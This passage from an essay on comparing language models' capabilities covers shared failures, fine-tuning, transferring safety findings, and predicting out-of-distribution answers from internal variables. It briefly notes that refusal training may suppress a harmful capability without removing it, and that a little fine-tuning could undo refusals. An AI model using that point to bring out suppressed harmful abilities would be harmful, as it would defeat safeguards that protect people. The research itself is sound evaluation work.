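| Equal scores on this test | How often the final answers are right on this kind of question | Scores on a fresh sample of similar questions |
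| Equal performance on harder or unfamiliar inputs | The steps that the new inputs depend on, and how reliably each model carries them out there | Tests of gradually increasing difficulty; checks that each model still computes the relevant variables |
| The same failures | The input-output function, including wrong answers | A comparison of mistakes question by question |
| The same response to fine-tuning | Often details below the algorithm, such as weights and spare neurons | Fine-tuning both models on the same data |
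| That an interpretability or safety finding carries over | Whatever the finding mentions, such as a variable, its encoding or a component | Repeating the key interventions on the second model |

Which model is more capable depends on the inference we want to draw, but once we have chosen the inference, the evidence determines the answer. Column and Estimator are equally capable for one purpose and far from equal in capability for another, which is unhelpful to a buyer who wants a single ranking. The more serious problem is that developers often release a model before they know what people will use it for. They then need a finer description than any one known use requires, and nobody can say in advance how fine is enough.

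Two models with equal scores may fail on different questions, so checking whether they have the same failures requires a finer level of description than their scores. If each model fails 50 of 1,000 questions independently, we should expect them to share only two or three failures, but they could share all 50 if they fail for the same reasons. This matters to anyone who uses one model to check another, because both models are wrong on about 0.25% of questions if their failures are independent and 5% if their failures are identical.

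*Fine-tuning*, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can reveal differences that don't show up in either scores or algorithms. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model with human ratings to avoid harmful outputs mostly makes it less likely to try to write hate speech, for instance, without making it less able to. Two models might both refuse every request in a test, one because it can't write hate speech and the other because it rarely tries. A little fine-tuning could undo the second model's refusals. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the computing power needed to bring out a capability this way could measure how hard it is to elicit.

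Networks that share an algorithm can still respond differently to training. The networks that Sager and colleagues trained to add with waves learned subtraction at different speeds, largely because some had more unused neurons.

Applying a finding about one model to another, as Sun and Toneva hope to do, is the inference that most obviously requires comparing mechanisms. How closely the mechanisms must match depends on the finding. An account of how GPT-2 steers attention away from the repeated name may also apply to Pythia, but a finding about disabling copy suppression heads would not, because those heads have opposite effects on performance in the two model families.

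A safety finding from one model may not hold for a larger model that has the same mechanism. Suppose that disabling some mechanism stops a small model from giving dangerous instructions. A larger model might have that mechanism and also, as Queloz and Beckmann would expect, a second one that could produce those instructions by itself. Finding the shared mechanism in the larger model would then falsely reassure us unless we also disabled it and checked what the model did.

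### Predicting success from internal variables

If we can learn how far a model's capability extends from its algorithm, knowing the model's internal variables should help predict its answers to unfamiliar questions. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Their five tasks included deciding whether an item's price lies between two limits and identifying an indirect object. They made questions unfamiliar by changing details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign or using names from another language.

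Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, uses variables that researchers have located on familiar questions with distributed alignment search:

1. Run the model on a new question and record the activations that encode one of the algorithm's variables.
2. Insert these activations into several familiar questions that the model answers correctly.
3. Check whether the model now gives the answers that the algorithm predicts. If it usually does, it probably computed the variable properly for the new question, so its answer to that question is probably right.

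Huang and colleagues compared this with two other methods. One uses the model's *confidence*, the probability it assigns to its own output. The other uses a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the end of the prompt. Each figure below is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

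| Method | Prices, familiar | Prices, new currency format | Names, familiar | Names, another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Probe | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The probe was the best of the three on familiar prices but not much better than guessing after the currency changed, apparently because it had learned signs of success that didn't carry over. Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of ten unfamiliar settings and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

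Counterfactual simulation did less well where researchers knew less about the algorithm. On familiar questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 0.785, while confidence scored 0.810. Questions on law and algebra share little except their format, so there was no detailed algorithm to test. Huang and colleagues also found that some variables in early layers strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it would be correct, probably because the model computes them either way. A variable can therefore have high interchange-intervention accuracy and still be a poor predictor.

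These results are good evidence that internal variables can help predict one model's success on new questions. They don't directly show that two models with the same algorithm will do equally well, because one might carry out its steps more reliably than the other. To find out, researchers would have to run the method on both models with the same new questions.

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 models from six families the same addition and subtraction problems in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English words, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian.

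For each model and format, they identified the 1% of MLP neurons that most influenced whether the model preferred its answer to a problem or its answer to the same problem with plus and minus swapped. On average, the digit circuit shared about a quarter of its neurons with the English circuit, about 14% with the Spanish one and 13% with the Italian one. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate in English (correlation 0.75) and Spanish (0.58). The trend in Italian was not statistically significant.

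The circuit also helped predict individual answers. When a model hardly used its digit circuit on a problem written in words, it almost always got the problem wrong. When it did use the circuit, it was more likely to be right but still often failed. This makes sense if the circuit is necessary but the model can also fail at reading the words or writing the answer.

But a simple measure based only on outputs predicted success at least as well. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, de Varda and colleagues compared use of the circuit with *entropy*, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. In English, entropy explained 11.9% of the variation in correctness and use of the circuit explained 11.0%. The figures were 20.4% and 5.3% in Spanish, and 11.1% and 6.0% in Italian. The circuit added some information beyond entropy in every language, but anyone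 who only wants to flag likely mistakes could start with entropy.

De Varda and colleagues also acknowledge that they identified which neurons the models use, but not what procedure those neurons carry out. Their results concern parts shared within each model, so they don't show that models with similar accuracy share an algorithm.

An internal sign can even predict which rule a model will follow without helping the model carry it out. In the bracket experiment, some attention heads picked out the points in a string where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Models with heads that did this on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. But when Li and colleagues disabled the heads, they found that some types had been suppressing that rule. A reliable trace of the algorithm may therefore be enough to predict a model's behaviour, though changing that behaviour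 requires knowing what the heads do.

### When behavioural tests are enough

Given how well entropy did, a sceptic might say that we can settle most questions about capability without examining the models' internals. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) supports this. It rates how much each test question demands of various general abilities, and how much demand each model can handle. A predictor built on the demand ratings predicts performance on individual questions well, including questions from new tasks and benchmarks. This approach requires no circuit analysis and works for any architecture.

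For much of the table above, the sceptic is right. Scores and shared failures are facts about behaviour, so the obvious way to compare them is to test the models. To find out how two models respond to fine-tuning, we can fine-tune copies of both. Testing Column and Estimator on twelve-digit sums is easier than mapping their circuits. Only the transfer of findings about mechanisms inherently requires looking inside the models. Even a safety finding may need only behavioural tests if we just want to know whether a safeguard works on a second model.

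We can't always run the test that matters. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, the doctor's unusual case may have no close precedent, and some failures are too harmful to wait for. Evidence that a model still computes the right variables can then add to a good record, as it did when the currency changed. This evidence is weaker than a direct test, and we get it only where someone already has a well-supported account of the algorithm.

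Ideas about mechanisms also help us choose behavioural tests. We can learn which bracket rule a model follows for the string "())(" by testing it on that string, without examining its attention heads. But a tester who hadn't thought of both rules would have little reason to try that string, and someone who looked only at Column's and Estimator's scores would have no reason to count wrong last digits.
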